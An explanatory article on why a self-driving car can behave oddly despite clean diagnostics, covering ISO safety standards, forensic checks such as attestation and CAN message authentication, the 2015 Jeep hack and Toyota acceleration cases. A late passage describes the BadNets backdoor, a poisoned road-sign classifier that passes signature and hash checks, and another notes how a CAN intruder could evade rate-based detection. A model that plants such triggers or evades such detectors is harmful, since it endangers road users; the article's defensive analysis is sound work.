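# Can a self-driving car's behaviour be predicted when its diagnostics show no fault, override or compromise?

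## What a clean diagnostic check establishes

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver. The car's diagnostics compare its components and software with their expected state. Some run on board throughout a trip, while others need a technician with a scan tool in a workshop. Occasionally a self-driving car behaves strangely, such as by braking hard on an empty road or rolling on towards an obstacle, yet its diagnostics are clean, meaning they report no fault, override or compromise. A fault is an abnormal condition in a component or program that can make it depart from its specification. An override is a command from an authorised person that replaces the system's own decision. A compromise occurs when an outsider alters or controls the car's software, data or communications.

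A clean diagnostic check rules out many of the ways in which a car can be broken. It gives very little information about whether the design suited the street the car was in, and a mismatch between the two can cause odd behaviour even when every component works as specified. A clean check therefore doesn't show that the behaviour had no cause or that nobody could have predicted it.

### One stop, from the sensors to the brakes

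When a car has to stop for a ladder in its lane, the information that should make it brake passes through the driving stack, the software that runs from sensing through perception, prediction and planning to control. Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe the diagnostics they built for such a stack on shuttle buses, which carry passengers in ordinary German traffic with a safety driver on board. Their description is detailed enough to trace the ladder example through the stack.

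The sensors are typically cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Control units usually test their own memory and circuits at start-up, and if they find a problem, they store a trouble code for the workshop to read. During the trip, the shuttles' diagnostics check that lidar data packets keep arriving at the expected frequency. Other components send a short signal at regular intervals, called a heartbeat, to show they are still running, or reply to pings from a watchdog program. Range checks flag any single reading beyond a set threshold as abnormal. Plausibility checks compare sources, such as the lists of objects that two separate detection methods produce.

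Localisation then works out where the vehicle is, and perception turns the laser points into a description of its surroundings. On the shuttles that description includes a cost map, roughly a grid showing where it would be bad to drive. The module that checks the cost map measures its delay and raises an alarm if the map arrives late. A map that arrives on time but omits a ladder triggers no alarm, at least from that module.

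Prediction estimates where other road users will go next. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and the diagnostic check tests whether the planner keeps submitting plans while the vehicle is under way. Execution turns the plan into steering and braking commands, which travel over the controller area network, the wiring that links a vehicle's control units. A brake controller can pass its own circuit tests and still never receive the command to brake.

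Each diagnostic module on the shuttles reports OK, WARNING, ERROR, or one of two other states for a part that is irrelevant at the moment or unknown. A group of modules goes to ERROR as soon as one member does. A panel full of OKs therefore means that many narrow checks passed: packets arrived, delays stayed short, values stayed in range, and programs responded. Orf and colleagues also allow for checks tailored to one component, such as comparing the output of object detection with a model of how objects normally behave. This comes much closer to checking whether the ladder is there, but it still relies on a model that an engineer wrote. Orf and colleagues also warn that a component that diagnoses itself may be overconfident and may have the fault it is looking for.

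The evaluation covered six scenarios in which the sensors, localisation or planning failed. The framework traced the failures to the right part of the stack, although a check further down the chain tripped slightly before the sensor's own check, which averages over a time window. This is decent evidence that the diagnostics locate the kinds of failure their builders anticipated, but it gives no estimate of how many other failures would go undetected.

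When a check fails, the vehicle needs a fallback. If a component essential to the driving manoeuvre has failed, the shuttles immediately slow down at 1 m/s², which brings them to a stop from 20 km/h in about 15 metres. For less critical failures, the software plans a stop that takes nearby objects into account. The end state is called a minimal risk condition, which reduces risk when the car cannot complete its trip. James (2022), in *Aurora successfully demonstrates AV fault management system*, reports that Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, demonstrated the same idea. Engineers fed in artificial faults that the system interpreted as sensor damage, and the truck switched on its hazard lights, slowed and pulled over without human help. The demonstration, which rests on the company's account, began with a fault that the system could recognise. If a vehicle fails to detect a ladder,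 it will not start a fallback unless something registers the error.

### Why a specification is the limit

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains the terms used in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail. It may cause an error, which is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. The error may in turn lead to a failure, which is the end of an intended behaviour. For example, a loss of power to a lidar's laser diode is a fault, and the wrong or missing distances that result are an error. If the car can then no longer detect obstacles, that is a failure.

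Each step in this chain needs something to compare with, a correct value or an intended behaviour. For a supply voltage or a message delay the specification provides it. For the question "is there a ladder in this lane?" the car has no answer key. Its best estimate of the truth is the output of its own perception software, which is the thing under test. (If engineers had a component that always knew the right answer, they would drive with that one.)

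The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a second standard to address this gap, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). According to its introduction, the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with deviations from it. ISO 21448 covers cars that can behave hazardously without any such fault, because they perceive their surroundings wrongly, because a small change in sensor input disrupts an algorithm, or because the decision-making software acts in a way that people did not expect. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the simple example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle under certain lighting.

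ISO (2022) defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. A specification that leaves out an uncommon road sign is an example of the first, and a sensor with too short a range is an example of the second. A triggering condition is the feature of a scenario that activates the insufficiency and causes the hazardous reaction. ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception or the classifier, and the triggering condition is whatever feature of that sign and road led to the mistake. Without the sign, the car would still have the same weakness, but it would drive along that road without incident and pass the same checks.

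When a triggering condition activates an insufficiency in a single element, such as a camera or a classifier, ISO calls the result an output insufficiency. An output insufficiency can produce hazardous behaviour by itself or only in combination with others. The ladder could be an example of the second kind. Suppose its thin rungs return few laser points, the camera software has no category for ladders, and the planner ignores small objects that only one sensor detects. None of these weaknesses need be dangerous alone, but together they make the car hit the ladder even though each element meets its specification.

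Whether to call such a weakness a fault is partly a matter of convention. ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but separates them because they need different countermeasures. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" broadly, to include rain, fog and stray radar reflections that corrupt a healthy sensor's output. They note that these correspond to performance limitations and triggering conditions under ISO 21448. The choice of definition affects what "no fault found" means. A camera blinded by a low sun has a fault in their broad sense, but a workshop that examines it the next morning will find nothing wrong.

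ISO 21448 also divides scenarios by whether the system behaves hazardously in them and whether anyone has identified them. The draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), numbers the two hazardous categories 2 and 3.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Developers can write repeatable tests for Area 2 scenarios, but they have to search for Area 3 scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a framework that automates this search in simulation. The framework generates a layout of obstacles, runs the navigation software through it up to a time limit, and tracks a safety measure. If the measure falls below zero at any moment during the run, the layout counts as a triggering condition and the framework flags an Area 3 scenario. Developers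 can then repeat the event using the file that describes the layout. Strictly, the scenario is now known and belongs in Area 2.

So the areas describe what the developers know as much as they describe the car. A ladder in the road can be in Area 3 for one company and in Area 2 for its competitor, and a single incident can move it from one area to another. When somebody claims that a car's behaviour was unpredictable, it is fair to ask who could not have predicted it and when.

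Area 3 is never empty. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet, and that testing and analysis can reduce the resulting risk but not eliminate it. They don't attribute all of this to machine learning. A system of hand-written rules on an open road would have the same problem, because its writers would not have thought of everything either. Learned models add opacity and a tendency for slight changes in the input to produce large changes in the output.

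### What could still explain the behaviour

No single standard covers every cause. ISO 26262 covers electrical and electronic faults, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a vehicle's security. After a clean check, an investigator still has six explanations to consider.

1. The checks missed a fault. Diagnostic coverage, the usual measure of how much a set of checks catches, is a proportion, as Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* glossary records, and a proportion can fall short of the whole. The glossary also defines common cause failures, in which one event or root cause takes out several elements; two sensors that go wrong together may still agree with each other and pass a comparison. Fusion, the merging of data from several sensors, adds a difficulty of its own. Possenti and colleagues observe that fusion can successfully mask a degraded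 sensor without identifying which sensor it is. The car drives well enough until it meets a scene in which the other sensors cannot make up the difference.

2. The checks missed a compromise. Tests for broken parts are poor at finding a competent intruder, since altered software can send its heartbeats on time. Engineers use separate tamper checks for this, among them attestation, a cryptographically signed report of which software a computer has loaded.

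3. An authorised human had a hand in it. A passenger may have pressed a button, or an operator may have given remote assistance, information or advice from a distance to a driverless vehicle that keeps doing the driving. A wrong answer from an operator is a perfectly valid message, and a check that looks only for someone taking the controls may not count it as an override. ISO places remote operation and assistance within the scope of ISO 21448 where they can affect the vehicle's decisions and create a hazard.

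4. The sensors received a false picture. Radar waves that bounce off several surfaces can produce a ghost target, an object at a place where nothing stands. The radar has measured real energy and works as built. Somebody may also have arranged the false picture on purpose without touching the car.

5. The design did not suit the situation. Gadd, in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, separates two routes. Hand-written rules can be incomplete, so that the car ends up in a scenario they do not account for. Learned behaviour can deviate because the road differs from the training data or because the training left scenarios out. Some of his examples are very ordinary: a long straight road looks to a radar like two parallel lines, which makes it hard to tell one stretch from the next, and parked vehicles hide the kerb that a localisation system uses to find its place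 across the road.

6. The behaviour was correct and only looked odd. ISO notes that the behaviour a developer intends may carry no unreasonable risk and still not match what a driver expects. A car that stops short of a parked van because its roof sensor has picked up a child behind it will look broken to someone on the opposite pavement.

If the diagnostics missed a fault, a compromise or a human input, the clean report was wrong or too narrow, and more diagnostics of the same kind help. They do little when the explanation is false sensor input, unsuitable design or misread behaviour, because the report can be entirely correct in those cases. The explanations can also overlap. A radar ghost is false input, but a planner that brakes hard for a target that appears only on radar is a design choice. Which of the two counts as "the cause" depends a good deal on what the investigator thinks the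 engineers should have changed.

An unexpected stop can also be a fallback. ISO's definition covers a response to a functional insufficiency the system has detected, or to an exit from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the developer specified for the system. A car that pulls over because ice blocks a sensor is behaving as its designers intended. Its log should record the reason, but a workshop that inspects the car after the ice has melted may not find the cause.

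### Four meanings of "predict"

A clean diagnostic check leaves open whether anyone could have predicted the car's behaviour. People who argue about this often have different prediction tasks in mind, and evidence that settles one can be nearly useless for another.

Engineers can replay a recorded drive by running the driving software again on the inputs it received and checking whether it behaves the same way. If it does, the behaviour followed from the software and the recorded inputs, which is strong evidence against the idea that it had no cause. A successful replay does not show that anyone could have predicted the behaviour, because the recording exists only after the event. Replay also needs a sufficiently complete recording and software that gives the same output for the same input, and Nolte and colleagues point out that some systems use non-deterministic algorithms. When diagnostics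 show no fault, the recording may not have been saved. The shuttles in Karlsruhe save up to 30 seconds of past data in response to component failures, so an incident that raises no alarm would need some other trigger to preserve the data.

Developers can forecast a car's behaviour in a known situation before the drive. If the car has stopped for a ladder on a test track fifty times out of fifty, they can reasonably expect it to stop the next time. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, call the danger in a single scene or scenario microscopic risk, and name scenario-based testing as a way to determine it. But a situation that seems known may differ from the tests in ways that matter. Fifty dry runs at noon do not obviously show what the car will do on a wet evening. With models whose output can jump after a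 slight change of input, even predicting the fifty-first run at noon requires a small extrapolation.

Estimating how often an event occurs is a statistical task, and it concerns what Betschinske and colleagues call macroscopic risk, the average over all driving. They work through an example from ISO 21448 in which an emergency braking system brakes for nothing. The acceptance rule is that unintended braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. If all vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

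B = M / A.

The example then treats false brakings as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate per kilometre. For a system that brakes falsely once every B kilometres on average, the chance of driving d kilometres without a single false braking is

P(none) = e^(−d/B).

To bring that chance below 5 per cent, d has to be about three times B. If B is a million kilometres (a round number for illustration), testers need about three million kilometres without an event to claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the system does better than the benchmark.

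Insurers and regulators rely on predictions like this one, but it applies to a fleet over many kilometres and can't identify when a particular car will brake for a particular sign. The Poisson assumptions are also easy to break. A software update can change the rate overnight, and a hundred cars running the same program past the same misleading sign are hardly independent. Betschinske and colleagues add that the same derivation gives test distances too long to be feasible for higher levels of automation, and that none of the shortcuts they reviewed can fully replace driving on real roads.

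The response to a new situation, one that nobody has tested or perhaps even imagined, is the hardest of the four to predict. It is also usually what people mean when they ask whether a self-driving car is predictable. A fleet rate helps only indirectly. It can include the effect of Area 3 scenarios, since test vehicles run into some of them, but it does not identify the ones still to come. Tests in known situations help to the extent that the new one resembles them, and judging that resemblance in advance is much of the difficulty. If a detector was trained on ladders only when they were strapped to the roofs of vans, predicting its response to one lying across a lane means guessing how far its training carries over, and a clean diagnostic report does not improve that guess.

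## How engineers check for hidden faults, overrides and tampering

Engineers who distrust a clean diagnostic report have to search for a missed fault, an intruder and an unrecorded human input. Suppose a driverless car brakes to a halt on an empty road and stores no trouble code. The engineers start with the logs and a list of the people who could have influenced the car. They then examine the software, the messages on the car's internal network and the car's movement. The order matters because a restart or a workshop test can erase evidence the engineers need later.

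### Logs and human inputs

Engineers must first stop the car from overwriting its records. Many recorders keep a rolling buffer, like the 30 seconds on the Karlsruhe shuttles, and a restart, a drive back to the depot or an overnight update can replace its contents. Engineers therefore copy the memory before they test anything, and compute a hash of each copy, which is a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Changing one bit of the copy changes the hash, so if somebody later disputes the evidence, anyone can hash the copy again and compare the result with the original hash.

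Several computers in the car write logs, each using its own clock. If the brake controller's clock runs 200 milliseconds behind the planner's, the combined log will show the car braking before the planner issued the command, which looks much like an intrusion. Engineers correct for this by aligning the logs on an event they all recorded, such as the moment the wheels stopped.

An intruder may also have edited the logs. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), the UN rule on vehicle cybersecurity, lists unauthorised deletion of event logs and unauthorised changes to diagnostic data as threats. Such tampering could produce a false "no fault" result, so engineers should not assume that the car's stored diagnostics are reliable evidence of whether somebody attacked it.

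Engineers next list the human inputs. In a car with a driver's seat, these include the pedals, the steering wheel and the switch that turns the automation off. A passenger in a robotaxi may have a stop button. Technicians can leave a car in a service mode, dispatchers can change its route or close a street to the whole fleet, and remote assistance staff can answer a request from the car. A useful record of each input includes the time, the account that sent it, the channel, the content and what the car did in the next few seconds. The content is easy to leave out. A log entry such as "operator connected, 02:03:11" does not show whether the operator only watched the video or advised the car that the lane was closed.

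UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to keep a record of overrides. The car must store a time-stamped entry when the driver switches the system on or off or overrides it by steering, braking or accelerating, and when the system asks the driver to take over. It must also store an entry when the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input. Without that entry, engineers could not tell a driver who never touched the wheel from one whose steering the system discounted. But the regulation is written for cars with a driver in the seat, and its list has no entry for a dispatcher or a remote adviser.

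The absence of a recorded override is weak evidence that none occurred if the recorder logs only the overrides it detects. A continuous record of sensor readings is much stronger evidence. If the brake pedal's sensor reads zero travel a hundred times a second throughout a stop, either nobody pressed the pedal or the sensor was faulty. Matching readings from a second, independent sensor make a fault less likely.

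### Which software was running

Engineers then read the version number of each control unit and compare it with the manufacturer's list. *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021), which covers software updates, requires the relevant version or identification numbers to be readable through the standard diagnostic port, the socket a workshop's scan tool plugs into. Altered software can still report the version number of the software it replaced, so the regulation also requires manufacturers to be able to identify every initial and updated version together with its "integrity validation data", which may include checksums and hash values. An engineer can hash the contents of a control unit's memory and check whether the result matches the manufacturer's value.

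The comparison has to cover more than programs. Regulation 156 counts a change of configuration parameters as part of a software update, and for an automated driving system engineers would also want hashes of the map, the sensor calibration and the neural network weights. A mismatch need not mean tampering. Traficom (2020), the Finnish transport agency, lists restoring the previous version after a failed update among the requirements for wireless updates, so a control unit may have old software because an update failed. An attacker can also force a downgrade to restore a vulnerability that the newer version had fixed. Engineers can use the update log to distinguish a failed update from a forced downgrade.

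Matching hashes show that the file in the car is the file on the manufacturer's list. A digital signature shows who released it. The developer keeps a private key secret and computes

s = Sign(private key, H(file)).

The car holds the matching public key and runs Verify(public key, H(file), s) before it accepts the file. Anyone with the public key can run the check, but only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes.

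Secure boot checks software signatures every time the computer starts. A small program in read-only memory verifies the signature on the first loader, the loader verifies the operating system, and so on up to the driving software. A program whose signature fails the check does not start.

Secure boot leaves engineers with an inference: the software ran, so it must have had a valid signature. Attestation gives them a record. Each program hashes the next one before handing over to it, and this hash is the measurement. A security chip then folds the measurement into a register:

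new value = H(old value joined to measurement).

The register begins at zero when the computer starts. With three programs whose measurements are m₁, m₂ and m₃, and with ‖ meaning "joined to", it takes the values

r₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁), r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ m₂), r₃ = H(r₂ ‖ m₃).

This is a hash chain. If an intruder replaces the second program, m₂ changes, and r₂ and r₃ change with it. The chip has no command for setting the register to a chosen value, so the false program cannot simply restore the expected one. The intruder would need a measurement that makes H produce the expected result, and nobody knows a practical way to find one when H is a good hash function.

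An examiner sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs the register's value together with that number. The examiner then recomputes r₃ from the manufacturer's list and compares it with the signed value. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old report made before the tampering. Engineers can easily spoil this test by rebooting the car in the workshop before they ask for an attestation. A restart resets the register to zero, so the attestation will cover only what loaded after the reboot.

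Hash chains protect logs in the same way. Each entry includes a hash of everything before it, so deleting entry 40 breaks the chain from entry 41 onwards. An intruder with full control of the recorder could still cut off the end of the log or recompute the whole chain, so the car has to send the latest hash to an outside computer at regular intervals.

### Traffic on the vehicle's network

The controller area network (CAN) that links the control units dates from the 1980s. A CAN message carries an identifier for its content, such as "brake pressure request", but nothing that proves which unit sent it. Any unit on the same wires can send a message with that identifier.

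Message authentication closes part of this gap. Sender and receiver share a secret key K, and the sender attaches a short tag:

tag = MAC(K, message ‖ counter).

Each message carries a counter and an authentication tag. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two differ. The counter goes up with each message, so an intruder cannot record a genuine braking command and play it back later. A classic CAN message holds only eight bytes of data, so engineers usually shorten the tag. A random guess at a 24-bit tag succeeds about once in 16.8 million attempts.

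A tag is weaker evidence than a signature because every unit that can check a tag can also produce one. An intruder who controls a unit that holds the key K can therefore send false messages with valid tags.

Anomaly detection compares traffic with a model of what is normal. Much of the traffic on a CAN is periodic. If a brake message normally appears every 10 milliseconds and an intruder adds a false one after each, the message rate doubles, and a simple counter will detect it. Other detectors flag impossible content, such as a speed that falls from 50 km/h to zero between two readings. An intruder who silences the genuine unit and sends false messages at its usual rate would get past the counter.

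False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. If a car sends 2,000 messages a second (a round number for illustration) and its detector wrongly flags one in a million, the detector will raise a false alarm every 500 seconds, or about seven times an hour. Engineers will make the detector less sensitive to reduce these alarms, and it will then miss some subtle intrusions.

Little public evidence shows how well such methods work for a complete driving stack. Roberts (2025), in *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*, describes his analysis of how attacks spread through the integrated hardware and software as one of the first of its kind, and his data platform as the only open-source one for the cybersecurity of autonomous driving. If he is right, outsiders have had little material for testing a supplier's claimed detection rate.

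### Commands and movements

The last step is to compare the commands that the driving stack sent with what the car physically did.

| Command in the log | Movement | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | The car braked | Perception, prediction, planning, or a human input |
| Brake | The car did not brake | Brake hardware, or messages that never arrived |
| No command | The car braked | Another unit's command, a false message, or a mechanical fault |

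For the stop at two in the morning, suppose the planner requested a deceleration of 6 m/s² and the car's motion sensor measured 5.8. This agreement makes a brake fault or a false brake message unlikely. The engineers must still explain why the planner issued the command. An intruder in the software upstream of the brakes could have caused it, or someone could have deceived the sensors from outside.

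Engineers should measure the car's movement using a source that doesn't depend on the suspect units. For example, a compromised brake controller can report false wheel speeds, so engineers can use footage from a shop's security camera, which the controller can't easily alter.

### What the rules require

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate, valid for at most three years, showing that it has a cybersecurity management system covering development, production and the years after production ends. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval. To get it, the manufacturer must assess the risks exhaustively, including the threats listed in the annex, and protect the vehicle in proportion to them. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, focusing on the high risks.

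The manufacturer must equip the vehicle type to detect and prevent attacks, and must provide "data forensic capability" for analysing attempted or successful ones. It must continue monitoring cars after customers have registered them, and must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. At least once a year, it must report the results to the authority and confirm that its protections still work.

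Regulation 156 similarly requires a certificate for the manufacturer's update process and an approval for the vehicle type. The manufacturer has to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates. According to the text in the Official Journal, it must also document each update's purpose, the systems the update may affect, whether any of those systems needed approval, how and under what conditions the update runs, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. If a car starts behaving oddly soon after an update, an investigator should ask for these records.

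ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard behind much of this, requires an organisation to manage cybersecurity continuously. The organisation must analyse threats and rate their risks, derive security goals and test against them, and handle vulnerabilities and incidents until support for the vehicle ends. The standard does not prescribe a technology, so a company can follow it without using attestation. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, notes that Regulation 155 corresponds closely to the standard, and points to the standard's clause on dividing responsibilities between manufacturers and suppliers.

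According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the European Union has applied both regulations to new types of mass-produced cars since July 2022, though the update rules have exceptions where the manufacturer does not change approved features after registration. Regulation 155 has covered existing types since July 2024. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne, gives June 2026 as the regulation's start date for new types in Great Britain. The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of using this approval system, so a robotaxi there may not have been through any part of it.

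The rules are still changing. In April 2026, the responsible task force discussed proposals on the remote operation of automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle documents. Approval covers a company's processes and a type of vehicle, so it gives some reason to expect good logs and protected updates, but it cannot show that nobody has tampered with a particular car.

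### The Jeep Cherokee, 2015

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on the road. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that they got in through the touch-screen infotainment system, cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and that the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

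In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) describe how they compromised a Jeep's radio and used it to reach the rest of the car. The radio was connected to both of the Jeep's CAN networks, including the one that served the brakes, steering and engine. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software weaknesses, noted that some of these radios had services listening on the Sprint mobile network. IOActive (2018), the firm where Valasek worked, adds that these services accepted connections without authentication. The researchers also had to load altered software onto a chip between the radio and the vehicle's networks before they could send commands that other control units acted on.

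Ordinary diagnostics were a poor defence because no component had to be broken and the false commands had the right format. CERT/CC says the car's safety systems could mitigate this type of attack but not completely prevent it. A driver could not count on a warning. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), which the manufacturer FCA US filed with the US regulator, has "not reported" in the entry for any warning that can occur. In *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to owners, the company wrote that unauthorised access could have caused a crash without warning.

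The newer checks would have done better. A hash comparison would have exposed the altered software on the chip if someone had run it before the intruder restored the original. Secure boot would probably have prevented the altered software from starting. Authenticated messages would have made the false commands harder to send, although the radio would have needed some keys for its normal functions. Comparing commands with the car's movements would have shown that the car did not slow down when the driver pressed the brake pedal.

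The manufacturer released corrected software on 16 July 2015, and on 22 July the mobile carrier closed the route through its network. The manufacturer then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners the update on a USB stick. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that about 80 per cent of the vehicles had the update by July 2016 and almost 99 per cent a year later. For those two years, an investigator could not tell from a car's model which software it had. The industry's design rules also changed, and Regulation 155's list of threats now includes unnecessary internet ports left open and ways to bypass the separation of networks.

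FCA US said in its recall report that it had not determined that the vulnerability was a legal defect, and that exploiting it took extensive knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. The attackers did need physical access to one Jeep to develop the attack, but the demonstration showed that they did not need to touch the one they attacked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened a query into the recall and listed one public demonstration and no complaints or crashes. The Jeep case is therefore excellent evidence that a remote compromise can happen, though it gives almost no indication of how often.

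### Toyota's unintended acceleration

The dispute over Toyota is about a possible fault that leaves no diagnostic code. In 2009 and 2010 the company recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. Many drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither problem seemed to explain. NHTSA asked NASA to examine the electronic throttle control, and the two agencies published their findings in February 2011.

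In that system, two sensors measured the pedal's position, a main processor calculated how far to open the throttle, and a second chip monitored that processor. NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code, tested components and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. They found no electronic flaw that could produce the large throttle openings needed for dangerous high-speed acceleration. One pedal, from a car whose owner had complained, contained tin whiskers, hair-thin growths of metal that had created an unintended connection between the two sensor signals.

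NASA also described two hypothetical ways the electronics could cause unintended acceleration without storing a trouble code. Two specific failures in the pedal sensors could combine to give readings that looked valid, or the main processor's software could malfunction without the monitor detecting it. The engineers had no evidence that either had happened on the road. If double sensor failures were occurring, for example, single failures should have been more common and should have left codes, but the repair records did not show that pattern.

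NASA considered it unrealistic to try to prove that such a complex system could not cause unintended acceleration, and wrote that the lack of proof that it had done so did not vindicate it. News coverage tended to leave out these limits.

In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard *Bookout v. Toyota*, a case about a 2005 Camry that crashed in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, an embedded software specialist who had studied Toyota's source code, testified for the plaintiffs that a single program task calculated the throttle command and also ran many of the fail-safes. He said that if a corrupted bit in memory stopped this task, the throttle could stay open and those fail-safes would stop too. The watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor if the software stops resetting it, could miss the failure because a different routine kept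 resetting it.

Barr also disputed Toyota's estimate that the software used 41 per cent of the stack, a region of working memory. He put the worst case at 94 per cent, and thought that figure still left out some uses. A stack overflow could corrupt neighbouring data. He testified that NASA had wrongly believed that the main memory had hardware to detect and correct memory errors.

Tests on a vehicle supported part of this account by showing that the driver could lose control of the throttle when experimenters deliberately stopped the task. They did not show that the task had stopped by itself in Bookout's car. A corrupted bit in working memory disappears when the power goes off, so this kind of fault would leave no trace, which makes the theory hard to confirm or refute. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before it could decide on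 punitive damages. The jury was applying a civil standard of proof to one crash. Barr's testimony is better evidence that the diagnostics could miss a dangerous software failure than that such failures explain the complaints in general.

Pedal error better explains many reports of unintended acceleration. After drivers made such reports, NHTSA examined 58 cars with event data recorders, which store a few seconds of readings around a crash. It set 18 cases aside and attributed 39 of the other 40 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal and one to a trapped pedal. A 1989 study for the regulator had reached much the same conclusion about an earlier wave of complaints. Drivers who make this mistake can sincerely report that they were braking, and will press harder as the car speeds up.

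The recorders relied on readings from the car's own electronics, so they were not fully independent of the system under suspicion. The sample was also small and not quite random. Even in a random sample, zero electronic failures in 40 cases would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true share of up to about 7 per cent. Pedal error probably accounts for most of the complaints, but the recorder data can't exclude a software failure in a few.

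When engineers list the human inputs to a self-driving car with pedals, they cannot rely on asking people what they did. Someone who presses the wrong pedal overrides the car without realising it, and will sincerely deny having done so.

### What a valid signature cannot show

A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact file, but not that the file is safe or that the computer kept doing only what the file's authors intended.

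An attacker can exploit a vulnerability while the software is running. For example, a badly written program that reads messages from the mobile network might accept one that is too long and let the surplus overwrite working memory. The attacker can then redirect the program without changing its stored file. Secure boot will have found that file genuine at start-up, and an attestation based on start-up measurements will still match. The intrusion may also disappear after a restart. To find it, engineers need evidence from the period of operation, such as network logs, crash reports from the affected program or unusual commands.

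Someone can also tamper with software before it is signed. Regulation 155's list of threats includes software manipulated before the update process, even though the process itself is intact. The signature then protects the altered version from further changes. An outside attacker who steals the manufacturer's key can also sign altered software.

Machine learning adds a version of this that is particularly hard to detect. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017) that somebody who controls a model's training can give it a hidden trigger. Their road-sign classifier worked normally on ordinary signs but classified a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would see good test results and sign the model, and every copy in the fleet would have the correct hash. An examiner would find no unauthorised change in the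 car, because the harmful behaviour is part of the authorised weights. Engineers would have to inspect the training data, search for triggers, or notice that the odd events have a sticker in common.

From the outside, a poisoned classifier looks much like one with an ordinary functional insufficiency caused by bad training. Both can misread the same sign while the software is signed and the diagnostics are clean. They differ in how the weakness arose, and the car may contain no evidence of that.

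### How far a clean result should change the odds

The chance that somebody tampered with a car that passed its tamper check depends on how common tampering was among the cases checked. Suppose engineers examine 10,000 unusual events with a check that catches 90 per cent of tampering and never raises a false alarm.

| | Tampering is rare | Tampering is common |
|---|---|---|
| Odd events | 10,000 | 10,000 |
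| Events that involve tampering | 10 | 2,000 |
| Caught by the check | 9 | 1,800 |
| Missed by the check | 1 | 200 |
| All events with a clean result | 9,991 | 8,200 |
| Share of clean results that hide tampering | 1 in 9,991 (0.01%) | 200 in 8,200 (2.4%) |

The check is equally good in both columns, yet a compromise is more than 200 times as likely after a clean result in the second column as in the first. A clean result multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.1, the share of tampering that the check misses. Odds of 10 to 9,990 in the first column become 1 to 9,990, and odds of 2,000 to 8,000 in the second become 200 to 8,000.

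A real check would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent events, the first column would contain about 100 false alarms and 9 true ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be correct. The second column would contain 80 false alarms and 1,800 true ones, so about 96 per cent would be correct. Where tampering is rare, an alarm justifies a closer examination but is a weak basis for an accusation.

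Nobody has a good figure for the real base rate. The Jeep query, with one demonstration and no crashes, is consistent with a very low rate, but successful intrusions may go unreported. The circumstances of a case should change the estimate. One strange stop on a wet night probably belongs near the first column, whereas forty cars stopping simultaneously in different cities suggest the second column or a shared software update.

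The 90 per cent detection rate is also unreliable, because it is an average for typical attackers, and a skilled attacker will choose a method that the check does not cover. Repeating the same check then adds very little, because it will miss the same intrusion again. A different kind of check, such as an outside recording of the car's movement, adds more.

Engineers cannot tell which innocent cause applies from either 1 in 9,991 or 200 in 8,200. In the first column, 9,990 of the clean cases involve no tampering, and any of the other explanations could account for them. The tamper check passes all of these equally, so it doesn't change their relative likelihood. If a design weakness was three times as likely as a radar ghost before the check, it is still three times as likely afterwards. To tell them apart, engineers need to know what the sensors recorded in the seconds before the car braked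 and what the driving stack did with that data.

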